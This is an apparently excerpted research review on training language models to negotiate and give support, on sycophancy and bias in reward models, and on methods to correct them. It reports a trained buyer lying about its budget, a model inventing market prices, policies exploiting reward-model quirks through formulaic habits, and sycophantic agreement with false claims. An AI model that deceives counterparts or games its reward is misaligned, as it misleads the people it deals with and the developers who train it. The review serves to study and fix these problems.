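A language model that bargains for a user can be too accommodating toward the other side. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, tried to correct this in Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already had its usual training as an assistant. Their method, SocialRL, has the model play games in which it represents one party against a counterpart with conflicting aims. It receives a single reward at the end of each game, which a program computes from the terms of the deal. For the buyer in a game based on Craigslist adverts, the reward is

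(listing price − agreed price) / (listing price − target price)

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1.

In one game, the seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer had a target price of $209. The untrained model opened at $209, which left it no room to bargain, and ended up accepting $275 for a reward of 0. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, turned down $250 and settled at $190, which earned the full reward of 1. When it played the buyer, the untrained model mentioned its private target price in 52.7% of its messages.

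Hua and colleagues counted how often the model gave away too much in CaSiNo, a game in which two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each camper privately ranks the supplies, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on its rank. The untrained model over-conceded in 17.3% of games. In one, it asked for all three food packages and dropped to one after a single refusal. Supervised fine-tuning on example negotiations raised the rate to 29.4%. Training the untrained model on outcomes instead lowered the rate to 13.6%. The resulting model conceded more selectively, mostly giving up the supplies it valued least and insisting on a minimum amount of those it valued most.

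Training raised the average score only slightly in this game, from 0.476 to 0.503, but much more in Marketplace, a price negotiation, where it rose from 0.174 to 0.838. On average, the untrained Marketplace buyer opened at 96% of the most it was willing to pay, and the trained buyer opened at 36%.

Outcome training did not make the model rude. The table shows the share of its messages that contained courteous language.

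| Game | Untrained | After imitation | After outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo (camping supplies) | 16% | 10% | 59% |
| Deal-or-No-Deal (dividing items) | 8% | 15% | 36% |
| Craigslist (price) | 53% | 15% | 51% |
| Job Interview (contract terms) | 35% | 12% | 40% |

In CaSiNo, the model that most often conceded too much was the least polite, and the one that did so least often was the most polite. Firm language, such as "final offer", also became more common, rising from 1% to 11% of messages in CaSiNo and from 2% to 43% in Job Interview. A model can therefore refuse a bad deal courteously. The reward did not depend on tone, so the extra courtesy may have helped the model get better terms, or it may have accompanied other changes. The politeness measure scores a "thank you" the same whether the model is refusing an offer or giving in.

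In a game about scheduling meetings, Hua and colleagues compared a model trained for scheduling with one trained only in Marketplace, which stood in for an untrained model. The Marketplace model booked a meeting in 92% of games but earned nothing for the person it represented in 63% of games. The scheduling model booked a meeting in 74% of games and earned nothing in 35%. Counting every booked meeting as a success would have hidden many of these failures and favoured the more accommodating Marketplace model.

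### Tactics that win a better price

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a larger Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, to buy products from another language model. They rewarded it directly for economic surplus, the room between what a buyer can pay and what a seller needs:

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

Here B is the buyer's budget, P is the agreed price and C is the seller's cost. Neither side knows the other's limit. With a budget of $56, a price of $30 and a cost of, say, $20, the reward is 26/36, or 0.72. Ending without a deal earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, the best move is therefore to walk away.

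The buyer's tactics changed in four phases over 60 rounds of training. It first learned to open with much lower offers. After about round 12, the offers were so low that sellers kept refusing, and long arguments often ended without a deal. Between rounds 20 and 30, the buyer opened a little higher and the deal rate recovered. Its opening offers then fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

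Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to more skilful persuasion. Conversations did get longer, with more pressure and justification, but the buyer may also have learned a better sequence of offers. Having it make the same offers without the persuasive text would show how much the words contributed.

On 128 new products, training raised the buyer's average reward from 0.013 to 0.766, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to high. Both buyers closed about 92% of deals, but in completed deals the trained buyer captured 84% of the available surplus and GPT-5.4 captured 44%. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer still scored higher than GPT-5.4 as buyer (0.408 compared with 0.182), but it closed fewer deals (75% compared with 91%).

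The researchers then changed the seller's manner. The table gives each buyer's average reward.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 | Untrained buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.766 | 0.402 | 0.013 |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | −0.017 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 | −0.158 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 | −0.369 |

Liu and colleagues describe the general-purpose models' results against begging sellers as "artificial empathy", meaning that the models conceded out of apparent sympathy. The figures barely support this explanation. Begging lowered GPT-5.4's reward by only 0.022 compared with a neutral seller, while insults lowered it by 0.276. GPT-5.4 already got a poor price from neutral sellers. Sellers who used insults may also have held out for higher prices, so the larger drop doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 gave in to intimidation.

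A reward for results does nothing to discourage lying. In one negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 and told the seller, "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepted. Hua and colleagues found a similar problem in the Craigslist game, where references to market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6% of the buyer's messages after imitation training. The game supplied no market prices, so the model invented some of these comparisons. Both tactics help the buyer and can be polite. If developers replace a preference reward with an outcome reward, they remove the bonus for pleasant wording but still need to check honesty separately.

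### A polite habit without a reward for politeness

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers instead of buyers. They used four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model and contracts with 7 to 10 terms. A program rewarded the seller for how well the final terms matched its private preferences, from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. The program gave −0.3 for failing to reach a deal and small penalties for formatting errors and slow negotiations.

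The trained sellers often gained by making the buyer worse off. With the standard learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, the largest seller's score rose by 0.078, and the buyer lost 93% as much as the seller gained. With the rate tripled, the seller gained about as much, but the buyer lost only 48% as much as the seller gained. The two sides were better off in total because they found more terms that one wanted and the other could give up with little loss. An outcome reward that counts only one side's interests doesn't distinguish gains from such trades from gains that come from the other side's losses.

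The most visible new tactic was stating terms in the opening message. After training at the tripled rate, the largest seller did this in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0%. This tactic may not explain the gains, because the 4.5-billion-parameter seller improved the most at that rate, by 0.089, but stated terms at the start in only 20.7% of negotiations.

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest seller at ten times the standard rate. After training, 53.4% of its messages began with "I appreciate", up from 16.1% before, although no reward model scored its tone. The seller was also more stubborn, and in the negotiations that failed it kept making counteroffers and repeating its refusal to concede. Courteous wording may therefore be a poor indicator of a model's willingness to compromise.

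The same seller's average score rose by 0.050, but the gain depended on the buyer. Its score rose by 0.112 against a GPT model and by nothing measurable against a Claude model. All its training opponents were GPT models, so it may have learned tactics specific to them. The final terms measure the result against one opponent exactly, but training on that measure can still teach tricks that fail against others.

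### Whether preference training causes over-concession

Hua and colleagues blame the untrained model's weak bargaining on ordinary assistant training, including RLHF, which they say encourages openness, agreeableness and a desire for consensus. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, likewise call agreeableness learned through RLHF a "candidate mechanistic explanation" for conceding too early. This is plausible because reward models often score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them. In a chat, the opponent's messages also appear where the user's normally would, so a model trained to please users might try to please its opponent. Neither study tested whether RLHF was the cause.

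Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining game isn't suited to testing it. Two agents divide 100 units each of A and B. The first values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. The best division gives all of A to the first agent and all of B to the second, for a total of 400 points. The total is 300 if they split everything evenly, and also 300 if one agent surrenders everything. The game's main measure is the total as a share of the maximum, so it can't distinguish an even split from complete capitulation.

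With no set format for offers, two small Llama models achieved about 75% and 76% of the maximum in the negotiations that succeeded, close to an even split. Requiring structured offers raised one model's figure to 84% but hardly changed the other's. At least for the model that improved, some of the loss came from how the negotiation was organised, since the new format reduced it without retraining.

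Two of Hua and colleagues' results also complicate the RLHF explanation. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose assistant that the researchers had not trained to bargain, averaged 0.708 across their six games and scored 0.985 in Marketplace, so whatever assistant training it received did not prevent it from negotiating well. Supervised fine-tuning produced the highest rate of over-concession in CaSiNo, although its training examples may have come from an assistant with preference training.

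A direct test would resemble the lunch-box example. Suppose a seller asks $275 for an item and the buyer's target is $209. Researchers could write four replies:

| | Accepts $275 | Holds at $190 |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | "Of course, $275 sounds fair. Thank you!" | "Thank you for considering it. I can offer $190." |
| Blunt | "Fine. $275." | "No. $190." |

A reward model trained on preferences would score each reply, with the buyer's instructions included in the prompt. Playing out the negotiation many times from each reply would show which replies usually lead to better prices. If the polite acceptance scored above the blunt refusal but led to a worse price, the reward model would be over-rewarding politeness, agreement or both. The scores for the other two replies would show how much politeness and agreement each contributed.

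None of these negotiation studies ran such a test, so the claim that RLHF causes over-concession remains a hypothesis. Researchers could also run the bargaining games on the checkpoints that Yang and colleagues used to trace sycophancy through training. A rise in over-concession after the preference stage would be much stronger evidence than the behaviour of a finished assistant.

### When the same judge scores the goal and the relationship

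Most social tasks don't produce a price that a program can read. In SOTOPIA, a simulated environment, two characters with private goals hold a conversation, and a language model scores it. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) used SOTOPIA to train Qwen2.5-7B with separate scores for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge.

GPT-4o scored each complete conversation and then rated every message's contribution from 0 to 1. A message's reward is the conversation's score multiplied by that rating, so a message rated 0.5 in a conversation that scores 8 for the goal gets a reward of 4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rewards from the conversation up to that point, then used it to train the policy. To combine the three separate rewards, they put them on the same scale and averaged them.

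The table shows GPT-4o's scores on the hardest scenarios. The starting model had already learned to imitate conversations written by GPT models.

| Reward used in training | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 |
| Goal only | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 |
| Relationship only | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 |
| Knowledge only | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 |
| All three | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 |

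Training on the relationship alone improved goal scores as much as training on the goal alone, and combining all three rewards improved them most. If good relations and good results usually conflicted, rewarding the relationship should have lowered the goal score. Good relations may well help people get what they want in these scenarios, which include cooperation as well as negotiation. But GPT-4o may also give a character a higher goal score just because the conversation is friendly.

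Human ratings give some reason to doubt GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o scored the model trained on all three rewards 0.60 points higher on goals than the goal-only model, but people rated the two almost the same, at 5.89 and 5.80. People rated both above a model trained with an earlier method, at 5.41, so training on the goal seems to have produced a real improvement. The additional benefit of rewarding relationships and knowledge is much less certain.

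Yu and colleagues also found consistent gains with five different AI evaluators and five different conversation partners. This makes it less likely that the policy had just learned GPT-4o's quirks, but AI evaluators may all score friendly conversations higher. Separate scores help most when their errors are independent. A pleasant tone can influence a judge's score for the goal but not a computed price.

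### Comfort and agreement in emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, separate three things a supportive answer can do: soothe the user, reframe the situation, or endorse the user's view of what happened and who is to blame. Suppose someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she no longer cares. "That sounds painful" soothes, "She may have had a hard week" reframes, and "She clearly doesn't value you" endorses. The endorsement can sound just as kind as the other two replies.

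The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the answers. The table shows how each role changed the answers compared with no instruction, in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers normally vary.

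| Role | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist roles both made the answers more comforting, but the friend role increased endorsement while the therapist role reduced it. Across all the answers, comfort and endorsement were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, so warmth need not bring agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did agree more with false beliefs, but their training examples had included validating language. The therapist instruction seems to have drawn on a style that combines comfort and challenge.

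Compared with the therapist answers, the friend answers were 13 percentage points more likely to agree with the user's explanation of events and 7 points more likely to agree with the user's moral judgement of others, but no more likely to intensify the user's feelings. A safety check for heated language would therefore miss most of this difference.

Ordinary raters didn't clearly prefer either style. In a study with 94 American adults, the friend answers averaged 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist answers 2.78. The raters also had trouble noticing endorsement when asked to look for it. Two clinically trained annotators had agreed on 30 instances, and a majority of the raters identified 18 of them (60%), compared with 86% of the agreed instances of soothing and 67% of the agreed instances of reframing.

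With only 30 instances, the 60% figure is too uncertain to show that endorsement is harder to notice than reframing. The clinically trained annotators also found endorsement difficult to judge. They agreed less on it (0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) than on soothing (0.80). The lay raters' disagreement with one another is better evidence that endorsement is hard to notice. Their reliability, on a similar scale, was only 0.08 for endorsement, compared with 0.29 for soothing and 0.27 for reframing.

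These results matter for reward models because raters can't consistently penalise what they don't notice. If they find the friend and the therapist equally helpful, their ratings give a reward model little basis for distinguishing the two. Equal ratings wouldn't teach the model to prefer endorsement, which is sometimes right, as when someone really has been mistreated. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether any of the answers left users feeling or acting better, so the study shows a difference in the advice but not its effect on users.

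### A reward model built on psychologists' preferences

Expert raters should notice more than ordinary users, but a reward model trained on experts' choices can still go wrong. Baldo and colleagues tested this by training a counselling model, built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, against a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The prompts came from 10,000 conversations with patients. They also tested the model at intervals on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations that was not part of the reward.

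The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the last of the 200 steps. By then, over 90% of replies showed at least one habit that the reward model appeared to favour, and the average reply showed more than four. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Other common habits were asking several questions at once and ending with a choice between two options.

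Such habits can be harmless in a single reply, and the ones just listed are formulaic rather than flattering. Repetition seems to have caused much of the decline in MindEval scores. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, the score for natural, unformulaic communication fell by 0.77 points, while the other four fell by 0.12 to 0.25. Communication therefore accounts for about half of the overall decline. Scores for clinical accuracy and the relationship with the patient also fell, so the problem went beyond style. The results don't show that the psychologists' reward model favoured warmth over good counselling.

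### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, subtracts points for such habits as they appear. The reward becomes

r_t(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × Σ h_j(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to conversation x. Each h_j is 1 if the reply shows habit j and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum covers all the penalties active at training step t. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so each penalised habit lowers the reward by half a point. A reply that scores 1.4 but shows two penalised habits gets a reward of 0.4, which is less than the 0.9 for a plainer reply that scores 0.9 and shows none.

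Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies and their scores. It looks for undesirable habits among the replies that scored above average for their prompt, and can add one new penalty at a time. A smaller model then checks every reply in training for the habits currently penalised. When a habit no longer appears in the sampled replies, the system drops its penalty. The process found 20 habits over the counselling run.

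The next table compares training with and without the penalties. AI models score MindEval, and Baldo and colleagues report results from several of them.

| Training | Judge | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| With penalties | GLM 5.2 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Reward model only | Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 |
| With penalties | Kimi-K3 | 4.13 | 4.06 |

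The penalties raised the best score and greatly reduced the later decline. GLM 5.2 is a questionable judge of this result because it also proposed the penalties, so training may have moved the replies toward what it scores highly. That explanation is less likely because scores from Kimi-K3, which had no part in training, showed a similar improvement. Still, three of the researchers also helped create MindEval, and the test measures how AI judges rate the conversations, not whether patients got better.

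The same thing happened in creative writing, where the reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories. Without penalties, the policy's score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8, when almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, it peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to remove the counselling habits from the reward model itself. They made about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred reply scored well and showed none of the penalised habits, while the rejected reply showed at least one. They added these to the original set of roughly 30,000 examples and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons was almost unchanged, at 78.6% compared with 78.5% before. When they trained a policy against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell as the reward continued to climb,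 but most of the habits that emerged were different.

Giving the reward model more of the conversation didn't solve the problem either. In another run, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model could detect when a reply repeated an earlier one. Without penalties, MindEval scores still fell and some of the same habits returned, including stacked questions. Dynalize kept the scores high in this setting too, but it requires a model to check every reply during training, and it can penalise a habit only after the policy has started to show it.

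## Ways to correct the score, and what each one costs

Penalties like Dynalize's take effect during policy training. Developers can also act earlier, by changing the comparisons a reward model learns from or by altering the reward model itself. Most of these corrections have reduced some bias in tests, but few researchers have trained a policy on the corrected score. Agreement bias has also been harder to correct than length or hedging bias.

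### Retraining on edited comparisons

Bharadwaj and colleagues took the four reward models whose preferences they had compared with people's and trained them further on 500 to 1,000 new answer pairs for each feature, such as vagueness. To make each pair, they found one in the models' original training data in which neither answer showed the feature, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They kept the other answer as the preferred one.

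On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The table shows the change for each feature.

| Feature | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

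Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. When the researchers trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, it fell by about 0.9 points.

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Disagreement rose slightly for sycophancy, the closest of the five features to warmth. The models had already chosen the more agreeable answer no more often than people did, and after retraining they chose it about 8 points less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, although the interval includes zero and the human raters often disagreed with one another on these pairs.

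If every new training pair sets a blunt, correct answer against a warm, wrong one, the reward model is likely to overcorrect. Suppose correctness adds s points to an answer's score and warmth adds t points. The correct answer then leads by s − t. Training can always reduce the loss by lowering t, even below zero, so the reward model can end up penalising warmth.

Adding the opposite pairs, in which a warm right answer beats a blunt wrong one, would prevent this. The loss on one pair of each kind is

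−log σ(s − t) − log σ(s + t)

For any s, this is lowest when t = 0. For example, when s = 1, it is 0.63 at t = 0 and 0.82 at t = 1 or t = −1. A developer who wants to reward tact slightly could also include some pairs in which a warm correct answer is preferred to a blunt correct one.

### Rebalancing the preference data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest two changes but tested neither. The first is to sort existing comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid, what it is about and how open the user seems to disagreement, then give more weight to the kinds of conversation that teach a model to correct users. The second is to use a more representative pool of annotators.

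Reweighting the data could help, as an invented example shows. Suppose the user is right in 80% of a dataset's pairs. Raters choose the answer that agrees with the user in 80% of those pairs, but in only 40% of the pairs where the user is wrong. Agreement therefore wins 72% of the time overall, and a reward model that can't distinguish right users from wrong ones learns to score it about 0.9 points higher. If the two groups have equal weight, agreement wins 60% of the time and the gap in scores falls to 0.4 points. Giving wrong users three-quarters of the weight removes the gap, but then the reward model no longer scores agreement higher when the user is right.

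Reweighting can't help where raters preferred the wrong answer. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement even with invalid moral claims, so extra weight on those pairs would strengthen the bias. Community Alignment is more useful, because its annotators favoured the less agreeable answer by 7.7 points when users made unsupported claims about themselves. For many other conversations, a developer would need new labels from raters who know the claim is false.

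Sorting the data also requires a grader that can recognise invalid claims, and any errors it makes would carry over into the new weights.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

A developer who can't retrain a reward model may still be able to edit its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer. Fein and colleagues did this for several biases. To correct the penalty for hedging, they collected pairs of answers that differed only in the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For each answer, they recorded h, the list of activations just before the model produces its score. The direction for hedging is

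p = average h for hedged answers − average h for direct answers

scaled to have length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations of every new answer:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how strongly the answer activates the direction, and α sets how much of that activation to remove. Setting α = 1 removes everything along that direction, which is called projection.

In many reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, w·h, plus a constant, so projection changes the score by −α(p·h)(w·p). If a hedged answer has p·h = 3 and the reward model's weight along the direction, w·p, is −0.5, hedging lowers the answer's score by 1.5 points, and full projection adds those points back.

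Projection largely removed the penalty for hedging. Before projection, a hedge in the right answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Afterwards, it changed each model's accuracy by no more than 4 points. On MMLU, the share of cases in which a hedged wrong answer beat a direct wrong one rose from 2–38% to 47–83%. Skywork-Llama-8B's scoring of hedges also became more sensible. It still scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one on 65% of the questions it had ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly.

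The researchers built the direction from the same phrase they used in these tests, so they also tried the correction on ordinary answers from RewardBench 2. In 257 cases, the correction changed which answer the reward model scored higher. GPT-5.1 rated the newly favoured answers 3.29 out of 10 for uncertainty and the previously favoured ones 2.40. The correction therefore also affected answers with other wording, though the difference was modest.

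Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction. It was between 69.3% and 70.1% after corrections for length, answer position and hedging, whether applied separately or all together. Fein and colleagues counted a correction as harmless if it lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. That limit is generous, since only about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard, but the average losses were much smaller.

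Removing too much of a direction can destroy useful information. In another experiment, the researchers projected out the reward models' preferences for low, medium and high stated confidence. The correlation between the confidence label Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred and its accuracy rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α = 1, but fell to 0.01 with α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even α = 1 reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, so each reward model needs its own α.

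A correction can also change the size of the scores without changing their order. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average lead of preferred answers over rejected ones from 20.2 to 5.2 points but barely changed accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues point out that in RLHF, shrinking every difference to about a quarter has the same effect as dividing the training pressure β by four. A developer who compares policies trained with and without the correction may therefore mistake the effect of weaker training for the effect of removing the bias.

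### Why agreement is harder to remove

Fein and colleagues applied the same method to agreement, using answers that accepted or rejected the user's suggestion. The table shows the results averaged over the four question sets. Harmful agreement means switching from the right answer to the user's wrong one, so lower is better. Helpful agreement means switching from a wrong answer to the user's right one, so higher is better.

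| Reward model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Helpful, before | Helpful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% | 64% | 44% | 29% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% | 50% | 82% | 28% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% | 35% | 47% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% | 24% | 39% | 27% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% | 18% | 44% | 26% |

On average, projection reduced harmful agreement by about 6 points and helpful agreement by about 24. The AllenAI model lost most of its ability to learn from users who were right. On mathematics questions, the rate at which it accepted wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

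This result arises partly because the direction separates agreement from disagreement, whether or not the user is right, so removing it should affect both helpful and harmful agreement. A better correction would need a direction that separates the two.

Fein and colleagues looked for such a direction by training a simple classifier on the activations, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For hedging, the classifier scored between 0.81 and 1.00, and removing a single direction reduced this to between 0.52 and 0.56. For separating harmful from helpful agreement, it scored only 0.49 to 0.77 even before any direction was removed. The reward models therefore seem to represent agreement with the user much more clearly than agreement with a user who is wrong.

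The information may still exist elsewhere in the network or in a form that a straight line can't separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) separated sycophantic from genuine agreement in assistant models, but reward models may represent agreement differently, or Fein and colleagues may have looked too late in the network. A reward model has to detect that a claim is false before it can penalise agreement with it, and editing its style preferences won't add that ability.

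### A penalty on agreement

A developer can leave the reward model unchanged and subtract points from answers that agree with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. As before, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting policy's answers that agree with the claim, and m₀ is the same average over its answers that correct it. Training makes agreement more common when m₁ is larger than m₀.

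Subtracting λ from the score of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). Agreement stays at its starting level when

e^(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀

Solving for λ gives (1/β) log(m₁/m₀). If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, training reduces agreement without help and no penalty is needed, so the full formula is

λ* = max(0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀))

In the earlier example, agreeing answers score 1.0, correcting answers score 0.5 and β = 2, so m₁ = e², m₀ = e¹, and λ* = ½ × log(e) = 0.5. The penalty lowers the score of agreeing answers to 0.5, the same as correcting answers, so agreement stays at its starting 40% instead of rising to 64%.

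Shapira and colleagues prove that training with this penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF produces, among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the starting policy does.

But the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing. A starting policy that agrees with 40% of false claims will still agree with 40% of them after training. In the open models that Yang and colleagues studied, much of the sycophancy was present before preference training began.

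The penalty also treats all agreeing answers alike, so it can't stop the most flattering ones from becoming more common. In the earlier example, corrections score 1, a rare flattering answer scores 3 and other agreeing answers score 0. The formula gives no penalty at β = 1. At β = 2, it gives a penalty of about 0.53, which holds agreement at 40%, but the flattering answers make up about 95% of agreeing answers, up from 5%. A detector that measured the degree of flattery could penalise the most flattering answers more heavily.

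Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computing power, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. This penalty holds agreement steady on average, but it will be too weak for some prompts and unnecessary for the many where the reward model already favours correction.

Both versions need a detector for whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user's claim is false. If the detector wrongly marks a true claim as false, the penalty discourages the policy from agreeing with a user who is right. Agreement can also be implicit, as when an answer presents only the evidence on the user's side. A policy trained against an unreliable detector may learn the kinds of agreement the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in a training run.

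The nearest experiment came earlier. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's activations and gives each answer a sycophancy score S. They then replaced the reward R with

R − λS

They chose λ so that, across answers to the same request, the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward. To test the penalty, they had OpenChat-3.5, an open assistant model, comment on 300 poems. The user said in some requests that they really liked the poem and in others that they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged how much more positive the feedback became when the user said they liked the poem.

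Choosing the best of more samples made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion when the samples were scored with the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but less when the penalty was included. The test used at most 32 samples and did not include reinforcement learning, which gives a policy more opportunity to exploit a probe's mistakes.

This success is consistent with Fein and colleagues' poor results for agreement. The main drawback of projection was that it also reduced agreement with users who were right, and Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether their penalty did the same. Their method also allows a stronger correction than projection, which only removes the reward model's existing preference along a direction. A developer can make λ large enough to penalise sycophancy in a reward model that had been neutral about it.

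### Training AI judges to resist bias

Developers can also train AI judges on misleading examples. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o add rejected answers to ordinary preference data. These answers contained subtle errors but strongly displayed a misleading feature, such as flattery, emotional tone or false authority. The researchers first trained the judge on a few worked examples of how to reason about such answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the better answer.

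The researchers compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The "overturned" column gives the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when the researchers added a misleading feature, averaged over 12 kinds of bias.

| Judge | Overturned | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.9% | 68.3 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary judge training | 20.7% | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
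| Bias-aware training | 10.8% | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |

Training with the misleading examples roughly halved the number of overturned verdicts compared with ordinary training, but it also lowered scores on the four general benchmarks by between 0.7 and 3.7 points. That loss may be acceptable for a judge that will score millions of answers from a policy being trained to raise its reward, but less so for one that only compares finished models.

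The judge may have learned to penalise the features. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and on 77.4% after the researchers added misleading features. A judge that ignored those features should do equally well on both. In most of the test pairs, as in the training data, the feature appeared in the worse answer, so a judge could improve its score by treating warmth or confidence as a sign of error. The edits may also have made some worse answers easier to spot, but the untrained judge's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 61.4% on the same pairs. Testing the judge on pairs where the better answer has the feature would show whether it overcorrects.

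### When a correction goes too far

Efforts to remove length bias show what overcorrection can look like. Earlier reward models tended to favour long answers, so the developers of newer ones selected training data to prevent this. Fein and colleagues tested the result on school mathematics problems. Each model compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a right answer of about 171 words, then with the same right answer padded to about 477 words. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer.

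| Reward model | Short right answer | Long right answer | Long right answer after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, gave scores that barely separated right answers from wrong ones of similar length, and its high accuracy with long right answers came from favouring length. The four newer models favoured short answers, so they lost accuracy when the right answer was long. A padded right answer may deserve a slightly lower score, but it should still score above a wrong one. Projecting out the length direction recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of these four models.

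On RewardBench 2, however, the newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, perhaps because longer answers there were often better. Fein and colleagues didn't compare the same reward model with and without the selected training data, so the data are a likely but unproven cause of the overcorrection.

The equivalent for warmth would be a reward model that scores a blunt wrong answer above a warm right one. In the lunch-box example, the blunt right answer scored 1.0, the warm right answer 1.8, the blunt wrong answer 0.2 and the warm wrong answer 1.3. The next table shows what happens if a developer subtracts a fixed penalty from the scores of both warm answers.

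| Penalty on warmth | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | The warm wrong answer still beats the blunt right one |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | Both right answers beat both wrong ones, and the warm right answer comes first |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | Both right answers beat both wrong ones, but the blunt right answer comes first |
| Above 1.6 | The blunt wrong answer beats the warm right one |

The average tone effect in this example is 0.95. A penalty of exactly that size produces the third row, where warmth is neutral on average but the reward model scores the blunt version of good advice higher. That would be a loss if people are more likely to follow advice when it is polite. The best penalty here is smaller than the measured bias, because some of the reward for warmth is deserved.

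Nobody has measured this kind of overcorrection for warmth. Some systems may not need a penalty, since the models in EVALUESTEER leaned toward colder wording and the judges in CALM marked down emotional answers. Penalising warmth in those systems could worsen an existing bias against it.

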